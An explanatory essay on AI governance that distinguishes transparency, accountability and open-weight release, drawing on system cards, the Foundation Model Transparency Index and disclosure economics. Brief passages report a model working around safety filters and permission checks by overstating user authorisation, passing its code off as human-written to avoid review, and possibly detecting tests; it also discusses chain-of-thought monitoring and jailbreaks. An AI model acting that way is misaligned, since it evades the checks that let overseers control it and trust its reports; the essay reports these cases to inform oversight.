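# Transparency and Accountability in AI Governance, and How They Differ from Open-Source Release

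## What an AI company makes and what it could reveal

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules that steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Two recurring demands on developers are transparency and accountability. Transparency means disclosing significant information about their practices. Accountability means having to explain their conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. People often confuse both with open release, in which a developer publishes its AI model for anyone to download. A company can do one of these without doing the others because of what an AI company produces and how much of it an outsider could possess.

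### How a company makes and serves a model

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large network of simple calculating units. Each connection in the network has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. A computer finds the weights through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release, though in practice the stages overlap.

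Developers first gather data, including text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They then delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and sometimes remove personal details. Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained the first version of their Apertus family of models on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project respected website owners' requests to keep automated collectors out, and applied those requests retroactively to older copies of the web.

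Training code then processes the data. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of text, and the code adjusts the weights after errors to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits a small working version of the method into 200 lines of code and treats everything beyond them as efficiency. A company's real code is far longer because it has to keep all those chips working at once. Reading either version shows how the model learns but reveals very little about what it has learned.

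An AI model's weights store what it has learned. *Kimi K3*, the model card (a public description) for a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, puts the number of weights at 2.8 trillion. Moonshot AI published the weights in 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. A person who opens one of the files will find numbers but no readable rules.

Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task. Fine-tuning, a second round of training that uses less computing power, turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on worked examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, as in mathematics and programming. Each step changes the weights, and the Apertus team published a separate copy of them after each one so that others can compare the model before and after.

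Developers also test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. For example, the American developer Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it tested whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or mislead users, and whether it could tell that it was being tested. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute also ran their own tests. Someone still has to judge what such results mean. Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. It acknowledged that this second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

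Customers use a service built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other parts. These parts include the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation, and filters, which block or divert certain requests or answers. They can matter as much as the weights. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has filters that pass some questions on cybersecurity and biology to an older and weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The company kept the same arrangement for the successors it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

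A developer can change the service without retraining anything. In tests, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by rewriting its chat service's system prompt. Within two days of launch, Anthropic had also changed how one of the new filters behaved.

Monitoring continues after release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Developers can also monitor their own use of a model. In the system card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

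### What a company can hand over and what it can only report

Some of what this process produces is files, and a company can publish exact copies of them. The rest is events and decisions, such as a test, a meeting that approved a launch, or an incident. A company cannot offer these for download, but it can describe them, produce records of them, or let someone in to look.

| Stage | What a company can copy and release | Facts about conduct it can disclose |
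|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Datasets; code that collects and filters them | Where the data came from; what the company left out and why |
| Pre-training | Training code; weights, including copies saved along the way | Computing power used; who approved the training run |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers and preference ratings; the final weights | What behaviour the company aimed for; who rated the answers |
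| Safety tests | Test questions and scoring code | Which tests the company ran; what they found; who decided to release |
| Service | System prompts; the code and weights of filters | When the company changed them; which customers get fewer filters |
| Monitoring and internal use | Little, because logs hold private data | Incidents and responses; how staff use unreleased models |

The difference matters because anyone with enough hardware can run a released model such as Kimi K3, test it and take it apart without asking Moonshot. Its model card also gives the number of layers and how much of the network is used for each token. Companies tend to withhold such details about closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists Mythos 5's number of weights, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

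Readers have to trust a company's statement about its conduct or find some way to check it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes a case from internal use in which the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. A researcher with the weights might reproduce that tendency, but could not learn from them that it had happened inside the company or what the staff did next.

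A model's weights provide only part of the information needed to estimate the computing power used to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For the larger of the first Apertus models, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. Anyone can repeat this calculation because the project published both figures, including the token count, which the weights alone don't reveal.

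Developers often release a model's weights without fully documenting its pre-training. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases, all with downloadable weights, against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. Only two releases met the criterion for the computing power of the final training run, although others gave partial figures such as hours of chip time. None of the 27 releases in the paper's open-weight group met the criterion for access to training code, partly because the paper put releases with substantial access to code and data in a separate group. The 14 releases in that group are more informative. All of them gave access to training code, but none documented the mix of languages in its data to the required standard. A developer whose documentation failed a criterion may still have done the work it covers.

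The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. But it also says that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets.

### Why people confuse the two

The confusion between transparency and open-source release comes from ordinary software. A programmer writes source code in a language people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The source code is therefore both the program's design and what the running program is built from. Publishing it lets a stranger read how the program works, build a copy and compare that copy with the original. If a payroll program underpays people, a patient reader can find the line of code that causes the error.

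An AI model has no single equivalent of source code. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that "source" once meant the complete blueprint, while "open weights provide only the finished artifact." Weights do the job of the compiled program, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that they do not derive from a human-written text in the way that compiled code does. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, even when they have all the weights. People can read the training code, but it describes only how the model learns. They can also read any page of the training data, but the data contain trillions of tokens, too many to read in full. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes that a developer can share or withhold code, weights and data independently of one another.

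An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its data, though how much is enough remains in dispute. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) criticizes developers for promoting open-weight models as open-source, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. Journalists also confuse the terms. Moonshot calls Kimi K3 "open-weight" in its model card, but Lv's (2026) news report is headlined *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

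The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe. In one of his examples, a scientist cannot look through the training data to see whether it contained the answers to a test, and so cannot easily tell whether the model worked them out or memorized them. But Marcus goes too far when he grants open weights few of the advantages of open source. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI also wants much more than weights, but in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) he concedes that people can run such a model on their own machines and keep their data away from other companies. That is very useful to a hospital or a small laboratory, although it does not tell them how the model was made.

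Developers face no technical barrier to releasing more than the weights. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues released the weights, copies of the model saved during training, the training code, the data-preparation tools, the tests, and the charter that sets out how the model should behave. They say fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones and have become rarer because development has grown more expensive and complex.

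### Two companies

Suppose one company puts its model's weights online but says nothing about its training data or risk tests. A second keeps its weights private but lets inspectors run tests, read records and question staff. Which company is easier to hold to account?

Real companies only approximate the two. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 covers the architecture, dozens of ability scores and the licence, but has no section on training data or tests for dangerous uses. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its own platform, lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot described elsewhere how it collected the data but did not release the datasets.

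Anthropic gave outside testers access and published a system card more than 300 pages long, but the card covers the sources of the training data in a few sentences. On its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats.

To assess the company with public weights, readers need to know how much outsiders can establish from the files without its help, and who can hold it accountable for everything the files don't contain. To assess the company with inspectors, they need to know who chose the inspectors, what the inspectors may see and repeat in public, and whether the company faces any consequences when they find fault.

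## What transparency asks of a developer

A company can call itself transparent because it publishes its model weights or because it admits inspectors. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if anyone can obtain its weights, but calls a company transparent if it tells the public the important facts about how it operates. The value of a disclosure depends on what it covers, who receives it, when they receive it and whether anyone can check it.

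### About what, to whom, when, and can anyone check?

Companies mostly choose their own subjects. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, borrow a test from financial reporting: information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably change a reader's decision. They observe that companies often describe the programmes they run, when readers would learn more from hearing where the real risks lie and who in management and on the board is responsible for them. (Both have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.)

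What counts as material also depends on the reader. An investor wants to know what could sink the company, a regulator wants to know about effects on the public, and someone asking a chatbot about a rash mostly wants to know whether to believe the answer. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. The groups wanted much the same things from transparency, chiefly accuracy and privacy. But 53% of the builders said current practice met their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the users. The sample wasn't random, and the team found most of the policymakers through personal contacts. Still, one would expect a gap in that direction when engineers write most of the documents.

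Timing matters because a report published after a launch can't inform anyone's decision to adopt the model. Google was so late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took up the matter, since the company had publicly committed to releasing them. Disclosure can also decline from one model to the next. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in ten model families and found that documentation of pre-training got worse in 11 of 24 comparisons and better in six. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and gave each one's share. Its later reports gave only broader descriptions, so readers can only guess whether the details in the first report apply to newer Llama models.

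Developers also need to make claims that outsiders can check. "We tested the model for dangerous abilities" is almost impossible to dispute. A critic can more easily challenge a statement that names the test, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Even detailed figures may not let readers compare companies. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about such monitoring, using five measures. At least one company had reported each measure, but none had reported all five, and Anthropic defines several of the concepts differently from the others.

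### How transparency differs from interpretability and release

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Smith and colleagues count both interpretability and releasing weights as kinds of transparency, and many other researchers use the word as broadly. This broad usage is a problem because a company can succeed at one kind of transparency and take credit for the rest.

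Even if researchers could explain exactly why a model refuses to help with a bomb but agrees to help with a firework, that wouldn't show whether the company ran its safety tests before or after the launch, or whether a manager overruled the people who ran them. A company could also publish all of those facts about a model that nobody understands. Releasing the weights helps with interpretability, because researchers can then study the model's internal computations directly, but it doesn't disclose the company's decisions.

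### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have run since 2023, is the most detailed attempt to spell out what a transparent AI company would disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other people build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use.

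The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports against the indicators. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, and an AI agent ran the same search in parallel. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their records, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

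The indicators specify what a developer should disclose, and the results show how far companies are from doing so. A fully transparent developer would name its five largest sources of each kind of training data, including public datasets, licensed material, its own users' data and text that other models generated. It would say how it filtered the material, what mix of languages and subjects remained, and how it paid the people who wrote examples. It would also give the number of computing operations in the final training run and in the experiments before it, along with the hardware, energy and water used and the carbon emitted. Companies did worst on these inputs. Five disclosed how much data they used. Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the computing power of the final run, and ten companies gave none of the key facts about environmental impact.

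To be transparent about risk, a developer would list the dangers it considered, publish its test results when it releases the model, name any outside testers, and supply the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which also help market the models. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and outsiders could reproduce only IBM's. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that the training data included some of the answers.

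A developer would also explain its release decisions, including the stages of the launch and the level of risk that would stop it. Seven companies disclosed such thresholds. After release, the developer would report who uses the model, how much and for what, and how often it enforces its rules. No company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use, although Wan and colleagues single out Anthropic for publishing an analysis of one million consumer conversations.

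Disclosure about incidents would cover security breaches and misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is one example. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, its cases include a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards.

Finally, a developer would identify any body that reviews a model before launch and publish its whistleblower policy, which protects employees who report wrongdoing. The whistleblower indicator shows a limit of scoring transparency, because it only requires the company to disclose its policy, so a weak policy can earn the same point as a strong one. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what companies disclose about models after deployment, also warns that a low score reflects missing public evidence and shouldn't be treated as evidence of misconduct.

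### Who scored what

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the first report | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
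| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

The five open developers average 50 and the eight closed ones about 35. Open developers also lead on average in each of the three groups of indicators, most of all on inputs. But the open group has split, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 81 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaging 30. The median is lower for open developers (32) than for closed ones (37). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, fairly concludes that openness "correlates with—but isn't sufficient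 for—transparency."

Even the correlation deserves some caution, because the sample is only thirteen companies and one of the 100 points goes to any company that releases its weights. Islam and Zaman, who took their 24 criteria from the index, had a similar problem. Releases with substantial access to code and data averaged 16.07 points and open-weight releases averaged 5.19, but they had partly defined the groups by that access.

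Comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic is more useful than looking at the averages. DeepSeek, the open developer, disclosed more about the model itself. It earned 75% of the points for basic model information and 44% of those for computing power, while Anthropic earned 25% and 0%. Anthropic, the closed developer, disclosed more about what it did with its model. It earned 60% of the points for risks, 60% for usage data and 57% for monitoring after release, while DeepSeek earned 20%, 0% and 0%. A single total hides this difference because every indicator counts equally, so a published change log adds as much to the score as a published risk test.

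The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. But the researchers had rewritten the test since 2024. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others were made stricter. The researchers also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points on average, but their results varied widely. IBM rose by 31 points, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37.

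Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained a model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. A year later, neither company disclosed that information about its newer model. The share of companies that submitted reports when the team approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

The December 2025 edition was still the latest on the project's page in early December 2026, so its scores describe models that the companies have since replaced. The scores are better evidence of the companies' habits than of their current products.

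### Why silence doesn't give companies away

There is a respectable argument that none of this should need a law. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, discusses it as "unraveling".

Suppose five AI companies have models that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 for safety. Customers know the scores but not which company has which, and they will pay more for a safer model. If no company publishes its score, customers assume each model scores the average, 30. The companies at 40 and 50 could then charge more by publishing, so they do. Customers now assume an average of 20 for the remaining three, which gives the company at 30 a reason to publish. That lowers the assumed average to 15, so the company at 20 publishes too. Customers then know that the last company's score is 10, even if it doesn't publish.

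The argument also holds without competitors. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples and cannot lie about their contents. If he labels a box as having at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, he might as well tell them everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The result holds if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman has withheld something.

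These are demanding conditions, and AI companies meet very few of them.

In Grossman's model, buyers can easily check a claim after the sale by counting the apples or weighing the diamond. A customer who pays for a chatbot can't learn from using it how many safety tests the model failed before launch, or whose books went into the training data. Customers who don't know that a particular test exists also can't easily tell that a company has withheld the results.

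The seller also has to know the quality of the goods, and buyers have to know that the seller knows. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye that if some sellers don't know their own quality, bad sellers can hide among them. Suppose the five companies are joined by five more that have run no safety tests, and customers expect those to average 30. If the companies at 10 and 20 keep quiet, customers see seven silent companies with an expected average of about 26. Both weak companies are better off silent, but the company at 30 still does better by publishing, so the process stops there. This failure is especially relevant to AI developers, who are often unsure how dangerous their models are. It also gives a company that fears a bad result some reason not to run the test.

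Real people may not be suspicious enough of silence either. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player held private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. Players with good news revealed it, but players with bad news tended to withhold it. Under the unraveling argument, almost everyone should disclose. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, and the players with bad news expected them to.

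A developer may also lose by disclosing, even if its model is excellent. Ranking five companies on a single scale of safety simplifies the market, since real products differ in many ways and customers want different things from them. The economists Hotz and Xiao show that when products and preferences vary like this, even a maker of good products may keep quiet when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can set off a price war. A developer that lists its training data also informs its competitors and the lawyers of anyone whose work is on the list. Wan and colleagues blame copyright litigation for part of the secrecy about data, and note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

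The argument seems to hold somewhat where buyers are experts. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68 on the index, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask questions and the staff to understand the answers. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid ranking near the bottom but see little benefit in ranking near the top.

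### The case for withholding

Some secrecy is better justified. Anthropic gave the same response to 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google left 30 undisclosed but gave more specific reasons for some of them. It argued that publishing both the number of operations used in training and the number of weights could let rivals work out its approach. This argument has some merit, because anyone with both figures can estimate how much data the company used, and it is expensive to learn by experiment how to balance a model's size against the amount of data.

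IBM and Writer disclosed such figures, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has much more to lose by doing so. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million.

Security is another reason to limit disclosure. Google also warned that details about its training data and how it acquires that data could help someone plant harmful material in it. A full description of a model's filters would help people get past them, and a complete report of a test for biological weapons risks in a model might include the instructions the test was meant to keep people from getting.

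Tests also become less reliable once they are public. Published questions get copied onto websites and from there into the next model's training data, and a developer under pressure to score well can train for the questions directly. Keeping tests reliable therefore conflicts with letting outsiders repeat them. The index encourages the latter by rewarding companies that publish the code and prompts behind their tests.

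Most of these objections are to full public disclosure, so a developer could still share different information with different audiences. It could publish its results and describe its method, but keep some test questions secret and let a trusted outside tester run them. It could tell a regulator exactly how much computing power a training run used and give the public a range. Vetted researchers could read the dangerous parts of a weapons test under a confidentiality agreement. IBM already does something like this by giving external parties, such as auditors, access to its training data.

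Companies can also be open about sensitive subjects when they want to be. Eight of the 13, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed how they protect their weights against theft, in detail that Wan and colleagues think does little or no harm to security. Some facts that companies now withhold may not need tiers. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, published in late 2026, Ritchie (2026) discussed Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would be "extremely transparent" and a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that "the public deserves to know what is going on". She proposed that the companies start by publishing the computing power behind each model, a number they already have. Google's objection is strongest when that number appears next to the size of the model, so a company could publish one without the other.

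Under tiered disclosure, the public has to trust whoever sees the restricted material, and can't tell whether a company has withheld a passage because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. If the company alone decides what belongs in each tier, it will tend to classify embarrassing passages as dangerous. Somebody else needs the power to overrule it, even where the law compels disclosure, because such laws usually allow some redaction.

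### Seeing without knowing

A deeper objection is that even complete disclosure may accomplish little. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an essay about holding algorithms to account, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that the ideal of transparency assumes that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten ways this can fail. An organisation can bury important facts under trivial ones. Disclosure can leave individuals to find, read and interpret everything without the time or training to do so. A system may also change so often that a view of it at one moment explains little about the next.

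These points apply fairly well to AI companies. Anthropic's very long system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is valuable to specialists but of little use to most people who talk to the model, and the company was already changing a filter two days after launch. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system as well as inside it, at the people and institutions that build, run and profit from it, because its effects come from all of them together and can't be found in the code alone. They don't conclude that secrecy would be better.

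Their objection about power is the hardest to answer with more disclosure. Transparency is supposed to work by shaming or alarming someone into acting. If a company discloses something discreditable and nobody can or will act on it, the disclosure changes nothing, and people who see this happen a few times may reasonably stop reading disclosures. xAI publicly scored 14 out of 100 on the index, which had no means of making it improve.

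## What accountability adds to transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index could embarrass xAI, but it couldn't hold the company to account because it had no power to make it answer questions or pay a fine. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability. Bovens was writing about the European Union, where he thought "accountable" had become little more than a compliment for good government. His narrower definition describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

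### The definition applied to an AI developer

The actor can be the company as a whole, its chief executive, or the manager who approved a launch.

The actor must have a duty to give its account. A law or strong custom can create the duty, and Bovens also counts duties that an actor takes on voluntarily, such as by agreeing to an audit. He excludes accounts that the actor is free to give or withhold. A developer that is free to publish good test results and withhold bad ones has no duty in this sense.

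The account also has to justify what the actor did, which a list of benchmark scores does not do. Anthropic came closer when it admitted that it was less sure than before whether its new model could help with novel weapons, because a forum could then ask why the company released the model anyway.

The forum must then be able to ask that question and judge the answer. A reader who notices that a company has dropped a test from its latest report can ask the company why, but the company doesn't have to answer.

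Scholars disagree about whether accountability also requires possible consequences. Some think that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information. For Bovens, though, the consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum needn't impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often can't punish anyone, but can embarrass an agency into paying compensation or refer the matter to a parliament with more power.

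Transparency falls short of this definition because a company can publish a report that no one in particular has to read or is able to question. Bovens still treats openness as an important precondition for accountability, since forums need information.

An AI developer has several possible forums:

| Forum | How it can question a developer | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand documents and answers, if the law allows | Fine the company or restrict a product | May lack experts or legal powers |
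| Court | Order each side to produce evidence | Award damages or forbid conduct | Usually needs someone with a legal claim |
| Company board | Question executives at any time | Replace the chief executive or stop a launch | Also has to protect the business |
| Business customer | Ask before signing a contract | Take its money elsewhere | Cares mostly about its own risks |
| The public | Ask through journalists, campaigners and elected representatives | Complain, boycott, or vote for new laws | Has no direct right to an answer |

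A company's board is a forum when it judges the chief executive, but it is part of the actor when a court judges the company. Forums also judge by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A customer may want fewer filters on a model while a regulator wants more, so the same decision by a developer can satisfy one forum and fail another.

### When many people contribute to a harm

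Even a powerful forum has to find out who did what. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faulty software, poor engineering and slow responses to complaints.

That case illustrates the barrier she called "many hands", in which each of the many people who contributed to a harm can blame the others. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose. One company gathered the data, another trained the model, a third fine-tuned it on medical questions and a fourth wrote the system prompt. The pharmacy then switched off a filter because customers found it annoying. Each might truthfully say that its work would have done no harm without the others' mistakes.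 *AI in your supply chain*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of work by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, reports their argument that such supply chains make this old problem much more complex and require rethinking how the law assigns responsibility. Open release lengthens the chain because strangers can modify a model after its developer releases it.

Bovens considers four ways to handle the problem of many hands inside one organisation. A forum can hold the organisation itself responsible, hold its leader responsible for everything, blame every member equally, or judge each person by their own contribution. Courts often choose the organisation, which spares them from tracing a decision through what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Judging individuals is fairer, but it requires records of who knew what and who approved the decision. These approaches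 don't settle how to divide responsibility among the five organisations in the pharmacy case. Contracts or laws have to do that, preferably before any harm occurs.

Nissenbaum's other barriers also apply to AI. People accept bugs as unavoidable in software, so they stop asking whether anyone should have prevented a particular one. They also blame the computer, as when a company says "the model made a mistake" without saying who chose to use it. Software companies claim the rights of ownership but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

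The excuse about bugs is hard to handle because it is often partly true. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspects no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks (ways of getting around its safeguards). It had said the same at launch. A forum could accept this and still ask whether the safeguards were as good as they could reasonably have been, and whether the company should have released a model whose safeguards it expected people to break.

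### Does transparency produce accountability?

People who call for transparency usually hope it will change what companies do. They assume that when a company publishes information, someone will understand it and be able to act on it, and the company will then change its conduct. Jonathan Fox, a political scientist, questions this assumption in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) and asks which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability. A 2018 evidence review by U4, a research centre on corruption, likewise found that the link isn't always straightforward in practice.

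The first premise can be false even when a company publishes a lot. Fox separates clear transparency, which gives reliable information about how an institution behaves, from opaque transparency, which doesn't. A 60-page essay on a company's commitment to safety would be opaque if it omitted the tests a model had failed.

The second premise holds only if readers have enough time and knowledge. If a company reports that its model succeeded at 14 of 40 hacking tasks, most people can't tell whether that is alarming. An expert would want to know how hard the tasks were, how many attempts the model had, and whether the company had seriously tried to get the model to perform as well as it could. The expert might also need access to the model to find out.

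The third premise fails when nobody with power both understands the information and wants to use it, even if others understand it. For example, a university researcher may spot a badly designed test but be unable to delay the launch, and a minister who could delay it may never hear about the flaw.

The last premise depends on what the company stands to lose. Fox points out that shameless actors may not mind exposure. He distinguishes soft accountability, where an institution has to answer for its conduct, from hard accountability, where it also faces possible sanctions. Clear transparency can help bring about the soft kind, but sanctions require an institution with the power to impose them.

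Companies in the transparency index disclosed more once the researchers showed them draft findings, so credible outsiders can get results by asking directly, even without legal power, at least when a company gives up little by answering. Companies may also behave better if they expect someone to judge them later. But researchers can more easily persuade a company to add a paragraph to a report than to cancel a launch.

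The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. The report describes accountability as a chain in which documentation, disclosures and access to models support independent evaluations, which then feed into consequences, including regulation and legal liability. The evaluations include audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. NTIA wanted consequences for companies that make unfounded claims as well as for those that impose unacceptable risks, so a company could be penalized for saying it had run a test that it hadn't.

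The chain improves on the simple argument because it relies on experts to understand the information and on regulators and courts to act on it. It also allows for confidential evidence, since an evaluator may see records that the public doesn't. But it lists what accountability needs, and the report could only recommend that the government encourage or require those parts.

Some people think the chain would cost more than it is worth. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the policy analyst Hodan Omaar argues that NTIA's report would have American businesses hire auditors and lawyers when they should be hiring engineers and developers. She prefers voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. She has a point about speed, since a legal standard based on last year's tests could require companies to run tests that no longer reveal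 anything. But a voluntary framework also lets companies refuse to answer questions, and those with the most to explain have the most reason to refuse.

### A promise the company can rewrite

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework and promises to delay any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. A year later, its new model seems likely to cross that threshold, and a competitor is about to launch. The company publishes a new version of the framework with a higher threshold on Friday and releases the model on Monday.

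The company has been transparent throughout, and anyone can compare the two versions. It also kept the promise in force on launch day. A consumer protection agency might act against a company that lied about following its framework, but it would have a much weaker case against one that openly changed the framework first.

Journalists can ask why the threshold moved, and a company that cares about its reputation may feel obliged to answer. Bovens would allow that an informal duty and informal consequences can count as accountability. But this duty lasts only as long as the company feels it, and that feeling is weakest when competition is fierce.

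Developers have a good reason to keep such documents flexible. They learn about new risks every few months, and a company that could never revise its framework might have to run useless tests while neglecting serious dangers. A better arrangement would let the company make changes quickly but require it to justify each one to a body that can object, such as a regulator or a board committee with the power to block the change.

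### A federal review with unpublished rules

A developer can also answer to a powerful forum while the public sees almost nothing. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

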